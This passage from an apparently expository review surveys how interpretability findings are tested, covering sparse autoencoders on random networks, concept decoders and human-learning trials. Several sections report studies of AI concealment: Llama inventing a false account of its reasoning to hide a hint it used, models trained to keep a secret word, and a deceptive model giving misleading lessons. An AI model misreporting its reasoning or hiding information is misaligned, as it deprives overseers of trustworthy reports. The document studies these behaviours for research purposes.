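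In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained networks, which fits an earlier finding that trained and random one-layer networks had distinguishable scores.

The noise version suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, a word such as "papers" always starts from the same vector, and the random layers can preserve enough of that vector for a sparse autoencoder to find. In the largest model, before any training, one feature was active on "papers". Its description identified the word correctly and added that it refers to written documents, such as academic papers, but the network had learned nothing about documents.

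Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of network with a different measure, the *entropy* of a feature's activity over tokens. If *q* is the share of its total activation that falls on each distinct token, then

entropy = −Σ *q* log *q*

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while features in the random copies tended to keep responding to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A fairer control would therefore compare a feature's score with the scores of random-network features that have similar entropy. If the random features rarely score as well, a high score is some evidence that the model learned the feature in training.

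Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can find more in trained models than in random ones, and object only to using average scores as proof. They cite earlier research on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. No single token identifies a chess idea such as a knight fork, so a random network may have less to preserve.

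In their 2026 sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In the restricted version that nearly matched full training on interpretability, each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, so these features could still learn a good deal. When they kept the random encoder fixed, and with it the inputs that activate each feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This stricter baseline weakens the claim that random features are just as interpretable as trained ones, though it is still striking that so many did well.

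Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore summarise activations fairly well even when most of the directions it uses are not the ones that produced them.

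Some measures pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people had labelled in pictures of birds and everyday scenes. Scores for matching features to labels fell sharply when the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, but another measure in the study gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. Matching features to human labels is a good way to find known concepts, but it can't confirm a concept that nobody has labelled.

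### Descriptions that fit and still mislead

Explainers usually see a feature's strongest examples, so their descriptions may fail on the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* also scored descriptions on randomly chosen passages, and concluded that its features' high scores were not an artefact of testing on the strongest examples. However, Paulo and Belrose found signs that a feature's meaning can change with its strength. They gave a language model five passages that all activated the same feature, four of them strongly and one weakly. The model picked out the weak one up to 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing if all five showed the same thing.

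*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions from OpenAI's project more strictly, treating each as a claim about exactly which inputs activate the neuron. Even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, precision was only 0.64, meaning that when a description implied a neuron would be active, it was wrong about a third of the time. Interventions also gave little or no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the model's output.

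A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without revealing what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "full stops" would get the same score in both cases, because the score only compares the description with the inputs that activate the neuron, not with the neuron's effects.

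### Features that defeat the describer

Automated interpretability can also reject a meaningful feature, as Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found with medical data in *Glyph*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that three existing networks produced from abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results. They kept the 397 features associated with at least one of 141 diagnoses in the following one to four years, then tried to describe them.

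For each feature, a language model compared 20 patients with high activations and 20 with none or almost none, and wrote one sentence about what set the first group apart. Given that sentence and data from 40 new patients in random order, the model then had to sort the new patients into the two groups. Holland and colleagues called a feature interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of them correctly. Random guessing would pass only once or twice in a thousand attempts, so a pass is good evidence that the sentence describes some real difference between the groups.

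By this standard, 88.6% of the features from reports were interpretable, but only 52.5% of those from scans were. The language model judged the scan features using only the accompanying reports, so it could fail either because a feature was meaningless or because radiologists hadn't written about the pattern.

Feature I76 was of the second kind. The automated method could not interpret it, yet it was associated with later sepsis and other infections. When radiologists looked at scans with high activations, they saw severely distended, fluid-filled bowels. They had the right evidence and already knew the concept. The feature is therefore probably meaningful, although a stronger test would have other radiologists use the description to sort new scans without seeing the activations.

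Feature I87 is more puzzling because even inspecting the scans did not settle its meaning. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 93 of those associations also appeared in patients at another hospital. It correlated most strongly with previous removal of the gallbladder, but the associations remained when Holland and colleagues accounted for this and several liver conditions. They suggest that the scan network may have learned a sign of disease that doctors have not recognised. I87 could also be a mixture of several known signs, or a general marker of poor health, which would explain why it predicts so many diagnoses. In any of these cases, it tracks something stable about patients, and a test that required a good description would have discarded it.

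### Training the interpreter to predict

In the methods so far, the explainer and simulator are usually general-purpose language models. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead train an encoder and a decoder specifically for interpretation. The encoder reads the activations of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reduces them to 16 active concepts per token from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the same model, receives only these concepts and a question about the model's behaviour.

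Training begins with ordinary web text. The studied model processes a passage, the encoder passes on concepts from the last 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the text that follows. Better predictions require more informative concepts, so the two parts improve together. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as the user's job. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't simply pass on the answer.

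The decoder could reveal information that the studied model's own answers left out. In one experiment, the researchers gave Llama a difficult question about prime numbers, along with a secret hint containing the answer. When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama's answer tended to describe a clever but invented calculation, while the decoder's output often mentioned the hint. In another experiment, the researchers hid a harmful request inside a story about a dream. The decoder identified what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every method without a Predictive Concept Decoder.

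Huang and colleagues argue that when an assistant succeeds at such tasks, "its competence implies understanding", meaning that it must have learned something true about the model's internals. This is reasonable if it means that the activations contain the information the decoder used, but it doesn't follow that the model used that information, or that a person can read the concepts. The first stage of training rewards the decoder for predicting real web text, not the studied model's behaviour, so recovering a passage's topic would help the decoder even if the model ignored the topic.

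A concept's description may also differ from how the decoder uses the concept. When a prompt implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts included ones described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could use these as signs of a male user, but someone reading the list might conclude that the model was representing particular people. Better prediction did not guarantee more readable concepts. On standard interpretability scores, the system roughly matched sparse autoencoders with 16 active features, and with more training data, autoencoders with 50 active features overtook it.

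Researchers can use the list of concepts to check the decoder's claims, with mixed results. When they asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself in refusing harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". But the same description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active on harmless requests. The evidence is better for the decoder's explanation of why the model mistakenly believed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

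A trained interpreter can also learn to miss information in a model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The subject models had learned to avoid revealing a secret word, but a general-purpose oracle could still recover it from their activations. After further training on one of these models, an oracle could become worse at reporting that model's word, even though the activations still contained the information. If a trained interpreter doesn't report a concept, researchers should therefore check whether it can report that concept in cases where they know it is present.

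## Human learning as the test

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging machine learners partly by what people could learn from them. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues summarise the three grades he defined. A *weak* learner predicts better as it sees more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as a list of rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the training data alone.

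By this standard, the bank's loan network is a weak learner. It would be a strong learner if it also printed its rules, and an ultra-strong learner if loan officers who studied those rules judged new applicants better than officers who studied only past applications. This comparison is the most useful part of Michie's definition because people can learn a lot from examples alone, and the machine should get credit only for what its rules add.

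### Measuring uplift

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison into a formula:

*E* = *C*ₑₓ − *C*

*C*ₑₓ is the mean score on new cases of people who briefly studied the machine's explanation, and *C* is the mean score of a separate group who studied the examples without it. The explanation is beneficial if *E* is positive and harmful if *E* is negative.

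Suppose 20 loan officers study past applications together with the researcher's finding, and 20 others study the same applications without it. On new applicants, the first group averages 78% and the second 70%, so the uplift is 8 percentage points. If both groups had scored 60% beforehand, comparing the first group's scores before and after would have shown an 18-point gain, but the officers could have gained 10 of those points from the examples alone.

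The measured uplift also depends partly on chance. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the uplift is 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14. With eight officers in each group, it would run from about −3 to 19, and the bank could not tell whether the explanation had helped. Measuring the uplift to within 2 points would take about 190 officers per group, and few of the published trials are close to that size.

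### A rule that students could apply but not discover

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they describe as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Their machine learner, Metagol, uses *inductive logic programming*, a method of searching for logical rules that fit examples and background facts. The concept was "grandparent", which takes four rules to define from "father" and "mother". For example, X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. To stop participants from recognising the concept, the researchers disguised the family tree as invented chemical reactions.

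The participants were 43 cognitive science students with a good background in logic. One group of 22 tried to work out the rules from examples, took a seven-question test, then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test. The other 21 did an unrelated task of similar length, then saw the rules and took only the second test.

| Group | What they had studied | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First group, first test | Examples alone | 1.76 |
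| First group, second test | Examples, then the rules | 5.24 |
| Second group | The rules, with no earlier attempt to find them | 4.33 |

Comparing the separate groups gives an uplift of 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.7 questions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The true benefit was probably somewhat smaller. Muggleton and colleagues left out the one student who discovered the rules unaided and got full marks. Including that student would raise the first group's average to 2.0 and lower the uplift to 2.33. The first group also scored surprisingly badly. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, and guessing on these would have earned 2.5 points. Many students probably declined to answer. If so, part of the uplift came because they were more willing to try once they had seen the rules.

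It is also unclear how much the students had to remember. In a related experiment, the program appeared again alongside the first question. If the rules stayed on the screen in this experiment too, the score measures how well students can follow a rule they can see, which is closer to simulatability than to learning.

Metagol's rules are everything it learned, so there is no question of whether they represent its knowledge faithfully. A description of a neural network's activations may not be faithful to the network. The students' success therefore shows that a machine's knowledge can be easy to use even when it is hard to find, but the trial doesn't test whether teaching can be used to distinguish a true description of a network from a false one.

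### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai and colleagues first tried to teach a learned strategy for noughts and crosses to undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They suspect that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands, and each territory holds one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in the original game, but few people would notice.

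The program, MIPlain, learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its two-move rule is to leave yourself with two "pairs" and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third space is empty, and the opponent can block only one. Participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions with the correct moves shown, and then answered rotated versions of the original 15. During practice, half also received text and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. The main analysis covered 58 online workers, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were near the average.

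The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins, improved performance on two-move wins (*p* = 0.028) and worsened it on three-move wins. The evidence of harm is a little harder to assess. The formula defines harm as doing worse than the other group, but the *p*-value in the results (0.005) seems to refer to a fall in the taught group's own score. The abstract also reports the difference between the groups as significant.

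Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a *cognitive window*. An explanation has to be simple enough to learn, and applying it has to take less effort than solving the problem directly. One-move wins fail the second condition because a player can just look for the winning space. For the first condition, they estimate how many possible strategies a learner would have to search through:

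*B* = *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Here *n* is the number of rules in the strategy, *m* the number of templates a rule can follow, *p* the number of basic ideas available (such as making a move or counting pairs), and *j* the largest number of conditions in a rule. With *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, a strategy with two rules is one of 1,024 possibilities, and one with four rules is one of about a million. MIPlain's three-move strategy has seven rules, so it is one of about 34 billion.

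Judging from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, online workers could cope with two rules and students with four. Seven rules exceed both limits, as the theory requires. But these estimates came from the same experiment as the scores they were meant to explain, so the theory still needs a test on new people and another game.

The descriptions also suggest that people can use a strategy without being able to state it. Of the online workers' descriptions of their two-move choices, only 2 of 37 from the taught group and 1 of 33 from the other group met the researchers' standard for a good description.

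### Explanations that language models rated highly

In those trials, experts had written templates to turn the learned rules into ordinary language, which takes work for every new subject area. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. A logic-learning program called Hopper learned to find faults in electrical circuits. Two language models trained on computer code described its rules, a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models scored the results.

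Each circuit had one faulty gate, and the participants had to choose the most informative first test. A test divides the possible faults into two groups, and its value depends on the share *p* in the smaller one:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four is worth 1, a split of two and six is worth 0.81, and a split of one and seven is worth 0.54. The researchers scaled each question so that its best available test scored 1.

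After the lessons, participants answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The best strategy is the same in all three settings. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had studied alone, 62 had received the machine-written explanations and 42 short explanations from experts.

The preregistered tests found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (*p* = 0.32), pipes (*p* = 0.85) or lists (*p* = 0.41). The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those who had read the expert explanations beat those who had studied alone by about 1.1 standard deviations and those who had read the machine-written explanations by about 1.0. Those who had read the machine-written explanations did no better than those who had studied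 alone.

This second result is only a lead for further research. The 56 people were split into three groups, and statistically significant effects in groups of about 19 tend to be overestimates. Pipes and lists showed an advantage only after the researchers divided participants again by reading time, and pipes showed it only on the harder questions.

Ai and colleagues conclude that language models' ratings do not predict human learning. But their trial isn't a clean test of the ratings, because they don't report ratings that directly compare the two sets of explanations participants read. The ratings they report compare the machine-written explanations with simpler machine-written ones and with expert templates from two earlier studies. The way the researchers chose the explanations is better evidence against the ratings. For one of the three lessons, several high-scoring candidates made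 the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to reject them by hand.

### Do people learn to predict a model?

In these trials, researchers taught people a task with a correct answer. Others have asked whether explanations teach people what a particular model will do, including when it is wrong.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, 32 students took 39 tests on a model that classified film reviews or one that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again, without seeing any explanations as they did so. The other kind was counterfactual simulation, in which students could see the explanation while predicting. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points,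 with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Predicting from memory | Explanation in view |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor (a short rule that nearly always gives the model's output) | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype model (the most similar known case) | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary (a few edits that reverse the output) | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
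| All four approaches combined | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the first column measures learning, and every interval in it includes zero. The intervals are too wide to rule out useful benefits. LIME's effect on accuracy, for example, could be anywhere from a 3-point drop to a 14-point gain. Each method had about four tests per dataset, and halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by dataset, LIME's interval for the income model excluded zero (+11.3 ± 8.8). The two groupings give 20 estimates, and two of them have intervals that exclude zero. About one in 20 would do so by chance even if no method worked.

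The students' ratings of the explanations could not replace the test. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so higher ratings did not reliably predict higher accuracy there.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that the same students saw every item first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have affected the second score. They instead put different people in each condition. Their participants studied five images with an image classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs on seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Most also saw a heatmap on each study image showing which parts had influenced the classifier's output. The test images had no heatmaps, but participants could look back at earlier material.

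The researchers recruited 1,150 people online, and their three main experiments cover the 723 who passed screening, about 30 in each condition. The researchers measured *utility*, the accuracy of people who studied images with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same images without explanations. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves from two plant families | Two species of fox |
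|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its outputs correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who had seen none. This is good evidence that an explanation can teach people how a model behaves. The classifier got half the images wrong, so knowing the animals would not have helped people predict its outputs.

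The uninformative control was a heatmap of the parts of an image that naturally catch the eye, made without using the classifier. It tests whether people do better only because a heatmap makes them pay more attention. Colin and colleagues conclude that such maps lowered people's scores, but on the leaf images the control group scored slightly higher than the group without heatmaps.

None of the heatmaps helped with the fox images. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier relies on their width, shape or colour. In support of this explanation, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But they tested only three sets of images, so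 other differences between the sets could explain the pattern.

Heatmaps that scored higher for faithfulness were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. The faithfulness measure is how far the classifier's score drops as researchers remove the highlighted pixels, and it has known flaws. But even a heatmap that marks exactly the right pixels may be too detailed for anyone to find a rule in it.

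Even with 30 people per condition, some comparisons remained undecided. On leaves, the utility of integrated gradients (1.11) was significant and that of Grad-CAM (1.10) was not, but this is no reason to think that integrated gradients teaches better.

### Learning what a machine discovered

The participants in these studies learned things the researchers already knew or could easily find out. Human learning would be a more impressive test if the machine had learned something that people did not know.

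Go is the best-known case. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that experts found alien. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals' play improved after such programs appeared. The professionals could study the programs' games and recommended moves, so they didn't need an interpretability finding to improve. Because strong programs soon became available to everyone, there was also no comparison group, and other changes in how professionals trained could account for part of the improvement.

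*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with a control. Participants made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only that route led to the 400-point links. People rarely find this strategy because they dislike losses. A machine player found it by practising on 1,000 networks in the time people took to practise on six.

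The 1,155 participants belonged to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one. They watched and copied that player's moves, then solved new networks and recorded their own moves for the next generation.

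In the all-human populations, one of the 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the strategy in every later generation, while in the other six it died out. People in the fourth generation after the machines could have learned from them only indirectly, through a chain of people copying one another, but they still scored about 229 points more than their counterparts in all-human populations.

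People in the mixed populations had learned only from the machine's outputs. Brinkmann and colleagues gave them no description of the machine player's network and did not pass on anyone's written notes. Between about 30% and 50% still wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, so many had grasped the principle. A person who had been told the strategy could presumably have taught it just as well. The result is strong evidence that people can learn and preserve a machine's strategy, but it is not evidence about how the machine represents it.

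The grandmasters' study of AlphaZero's puzzles is an intermediate case, because the puzzles were chosen using a finding about the program's activations, but the players saw only its moves.

Learning from labelled examples could easily be confused with learning from an interpretability finding. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists had not known was possible. If people learned to do this from photographs labelled using medical records, the network would have contributed only the knowledge that it was possible. Suppose another group were taught to look for a retinal feature that researchers had identified by studying the network. If that group did better than one given only labelled photographs, this would be evidence that the feature is informative. Showing that the network uses the same feature would still require a causal intervention.

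### Teaching through dialogue

Most of these lessons were fixed in advance, and people could not ask about what they didn't understand. In many studies of people working with AI, participants don't even find out whether their answers were right.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 such studies. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The reanalysis compared the joint performance of person and machine with that of whichever did better alone. The pair did better by 0.30 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) when participants received both explanations and correct answers, and worse by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they received explanations alone.

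None of the studies varied only the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. The machine's advice was also available throughout, so the results measure how well people did with its help, not what they could do unaided. Still, people plausibly learn more from an explanation when they can check it against the correct answers, so a trial that withholds the answers may underestimate what the explanation could teach.

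Kim and colleagues instead propose teaching through conversation, as in their plan for a chess tutor built on a language model, and call the general approach *agentic interpretability*. The model would take the initiative in explaining itself over many turns, and the user would gradually get better at understanding and predicting it. The idea of guiding learners through tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

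Some machine concepts have no name in human language, so Kim and colleagues suggest adding new words to the model's vocabulary. One word might stand for the model's notion of a good answer, which could differ from a person's. The user could ask the model to use the word, define it or give examples. They also imagine researchers talking to a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. This would combine teaching with causal intervention, because the researchers could compare the model's account of a component with what happens when they change it.

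The proposal depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could give a fluent but misleading lesson, and even an honest one might leave out important behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore think direct inspection may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. A conversation also leaves no standard explanation for other researchers to examine, though the model could write a summary at the end.

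They offer no experiment, and one would need more than an ordinary control group. A good tutor can improve people's chess with ordinary advice, so a comparison with people who studied alone could not separate the effect of the finding from the effect of tutoring. A fairer comparison group would talk for the same length of time to an equally capable tutor without access to the finding.

### Can language models stand in for human subjects?

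Trials with people are slow and expensive, so simulated participants are an attractive alternative. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of five human studies. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched people's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

One of the studies had taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol levels. People who saw how a change in the inputs would have altered the outcome scored 63.6%, those who received causal explanations scored 61.4%, and those who received neither scored 59.0%. The models had probably already learned the formula, so Kenny and colleagues built an artificial dataset with meaningless names and random relationships. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and 13 had a positive correlation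 with the human results. The average correlation was 0.71.

Those figures are encouraging but less impressive than they sound. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the human one exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. Eight exact matches in 14 is well above one in six, but models with similar training may succeed or fail together. The analysis also treats the human order as certain, although conditions about two points apart could easily have ranked differently with other participants.

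More importantly, the models didn't have to learn the way people did, because the examples and explanations were in their prompt when they answered. A model doesn't forget such a lesson or get bored, which are common reasons human lessons fail. It may also handle explanations too long for a person, such as the ones that failed in the circuit trial.

Agreement was weaker in some of the other studies. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order perfectly on the teaching task but had a correlation of −0.5 on a task that involved improving a classifier over several attempts. On one text-classification task, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their performance only slightly. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement human trials, not replace them.

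Their models took the test, whereas those in the circuit study read explanations and rated them. Taking the test is probably better, for the same reason that testing people is better than asking for their opinions. But agreement on averages doesn't mean that a model can predict how a particular person will respond, and in Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, model and person often disagreed. Simulated participants could be useful for discarding the weakest of many explanations before testing the rest on people.

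### What uplift misses

Uplift measures the effect of a particular lesson on particular people, so it can be low for a true finding and high for a false one.

Prior knowledge can hide the value of an explanation, as it probably did for the adults who studied noughts and crosses. Too little knowledge can hide it too. Metagol's rules helped students who had studied logic, but people who hadn't might not have understood them. A researcher who reports no uplift therefore needs to show that the participants had room to improve and enough background to follow the lesson.

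*Motivation* can raise or lower the score. A colourful heatmap may hold people's attention whatever it shows, while a long explanation may lose it. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Some of the heatmaps that failed in their study might have helped an engineer who spent a week with the classifier. Lessons that succeed may also work only on people who have a reason to concentrate.

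A description can help people predict a model's behavior even if it doesn't match the model's mechanism. Sailors, for example, have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. In a controlled trial, a trainee who learned this picture would navigate better than one who had only studied logs of past voyages, even though no such sphere exists.

Complexity can make a true finding impossible to teach. MIPlain's strategy for winning in three moves was correct, but people who studied it played worse. Ai and colleagues suggest breaking such strategies into smaller lessons, which might make this one teachable. Other findings may be harder to break up. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes better than any person can but has not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.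 If researchers correctly identified a pattern that AlphaFold relies on, biologists might still be unable to apply it without the program, and their failure would be only weak evidence against the finding.

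## What each test misses and which checks fill the gaps

People, student networks and simulators can all improve for reasons unrelated to the finding. These reasons differ from test to test, so an explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. In June 2026, Hong and Roth made the most direct comparison so far by scoring the same explanations both with a simulator and by training a student.

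### The same explanations under two tests

Three language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted a model's second answer from its first, with or without an explanation. The student, a smaller Qwen model, trained on a model's answers, with or without explanations, and then answered new questions given only the passage.

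Four of the explanation formats used an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. For the other two, the models wrote the explanations themselves. The table shows the gain in exact agreement with the model, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Simulator, Llama | Simulator, Mistral | Student, Llama | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
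| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

The two tests' results differ most for the influential sentences, which helped the simulator a great deal but didn't help the students at all. Mistral's step-by-step reasoning was far more useful to the simulator than the explanations it wrote afterwards, but slightly less useful to the student. For Llama, the rank correlation between how much the six formats helped the simulator and how much they helped the student is only 0.09, although some of the student's scores differ by only a few answers.

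Hong and Roth calculate a rank correlation for each format to see whether the models whose explanations helped the simulator most also helped the student most. The correlation was strongest for step-by-step reasoning and weaker or negative for the attribution formats. For the most influential sentence, the correlation calculated from their published gains is about −0.3. Each correlation uses only six pairs of numbers (three models and two measures of agreement), so it is much weaker evidence than the gap between 16.9 and −1.0 in the table.

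The sentences probably helped the simulator because they told it about the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth print give the simulator both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. Any sentence from the passage could therefore help it answer the second question, whether or not the sentence revealed anything about the model. The students had the whole passage, so a quotation from it gave them no new facts.

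A control supports part of this account. The simulator's predictions of Llama's answers still improved by 4.5 points when Hong and Roth gave it random sentences. The other 12.5 points depended on choosing the influential sentence. But that sentence is probably the one containing the answer to the first question, and any competent reader could have picked it out.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the model

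Replacing a model's explanation with another model's shows how much the original revealed about that particular model. Hong and Roth did this with step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved the simulator's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

Those two figures are not quite comparable, because some models' answers may be harder to predict than others, regardless of the explanation given. Reading down a column of this table gives a fairer comparison, because each column shows how well different models' reasoning helps predict the same model.

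| Whose reasoning the simulator saw | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | **24.0** | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral's | 19.0 | **18.4** | 21.8 |
| Qwen's | 22.8 | 17.4 | **22.3** |

Each model's own reasoning helped most for predicting that model, but other models' reasoning helped almost as much. On average, it preserved 87% of the gain for Llama, 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen. Mayne and colleagues also found an advantage for models' own explanations, using different models and questions. When Hong and Roth gave partial credit for overlapping words, Mistral's reasoning was slightly better than Qwen's own for predicting Qwen (24.9 against 24.0).

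The control works because the gain has two parts:

gain from a model's own explanation = (help with the task) + (information about that model)

Another model of similar ability should provide about the same help with the task but less information about the first model. Subtracting its gain from the first model's gain estimates how much comes from information about the first model. For Llama, this is 24.0 − 20.9 = 3.1 points.

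One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how an explanation can help with the task. The simulator had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. It correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer after seeing the model's reasoning, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine. Anyone who had read the passage could have supplied that information.

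The subtraction removes too much if the two models misread a passage in the same way, because each one's reasoning then contains information about the other. It removes too little if the second model is worse at the task, because its reasoning then gives less help. The second model should therefore be about as accurate as the first and, where possible, have given the same answer.

### What each test can support

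A finding can be real in any of four senses: the regularity is learnable, the activations represent the information, the model uses what was found, or the pattern is named correctly. The table shows what a good result on each test supports, assuming the researchers ran suitable controls, and includes causal intervention for comparison.

| Test | Regularity | Representation | Use | Naming | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
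|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on chosen examples | Yes | Weakly | No | No | The student gets better at the task in general, or picks up unrelated traits of the teacher | The student already knows the pattern or cannot learn it |
| Student trained with explanations | Yes | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | The explanations are good hints about the task | The student has enough examples to do without them |
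| Simulator predicting outputs | Yes, in the model's behaviour | No | Only for properties of the input | Weakly | The explanation supplies facts about the question or gives away the answer | The simulator can already predict the model |
| Simulator predicting a feature's activity | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | The description would fit a random network's feature equally well | The describer has no words for the pattern |
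| People tested without help | Yes | No | No | Only if the lesson included the name | Practice, or familiarity with the machine's style | The finding is too complex or already familiar |
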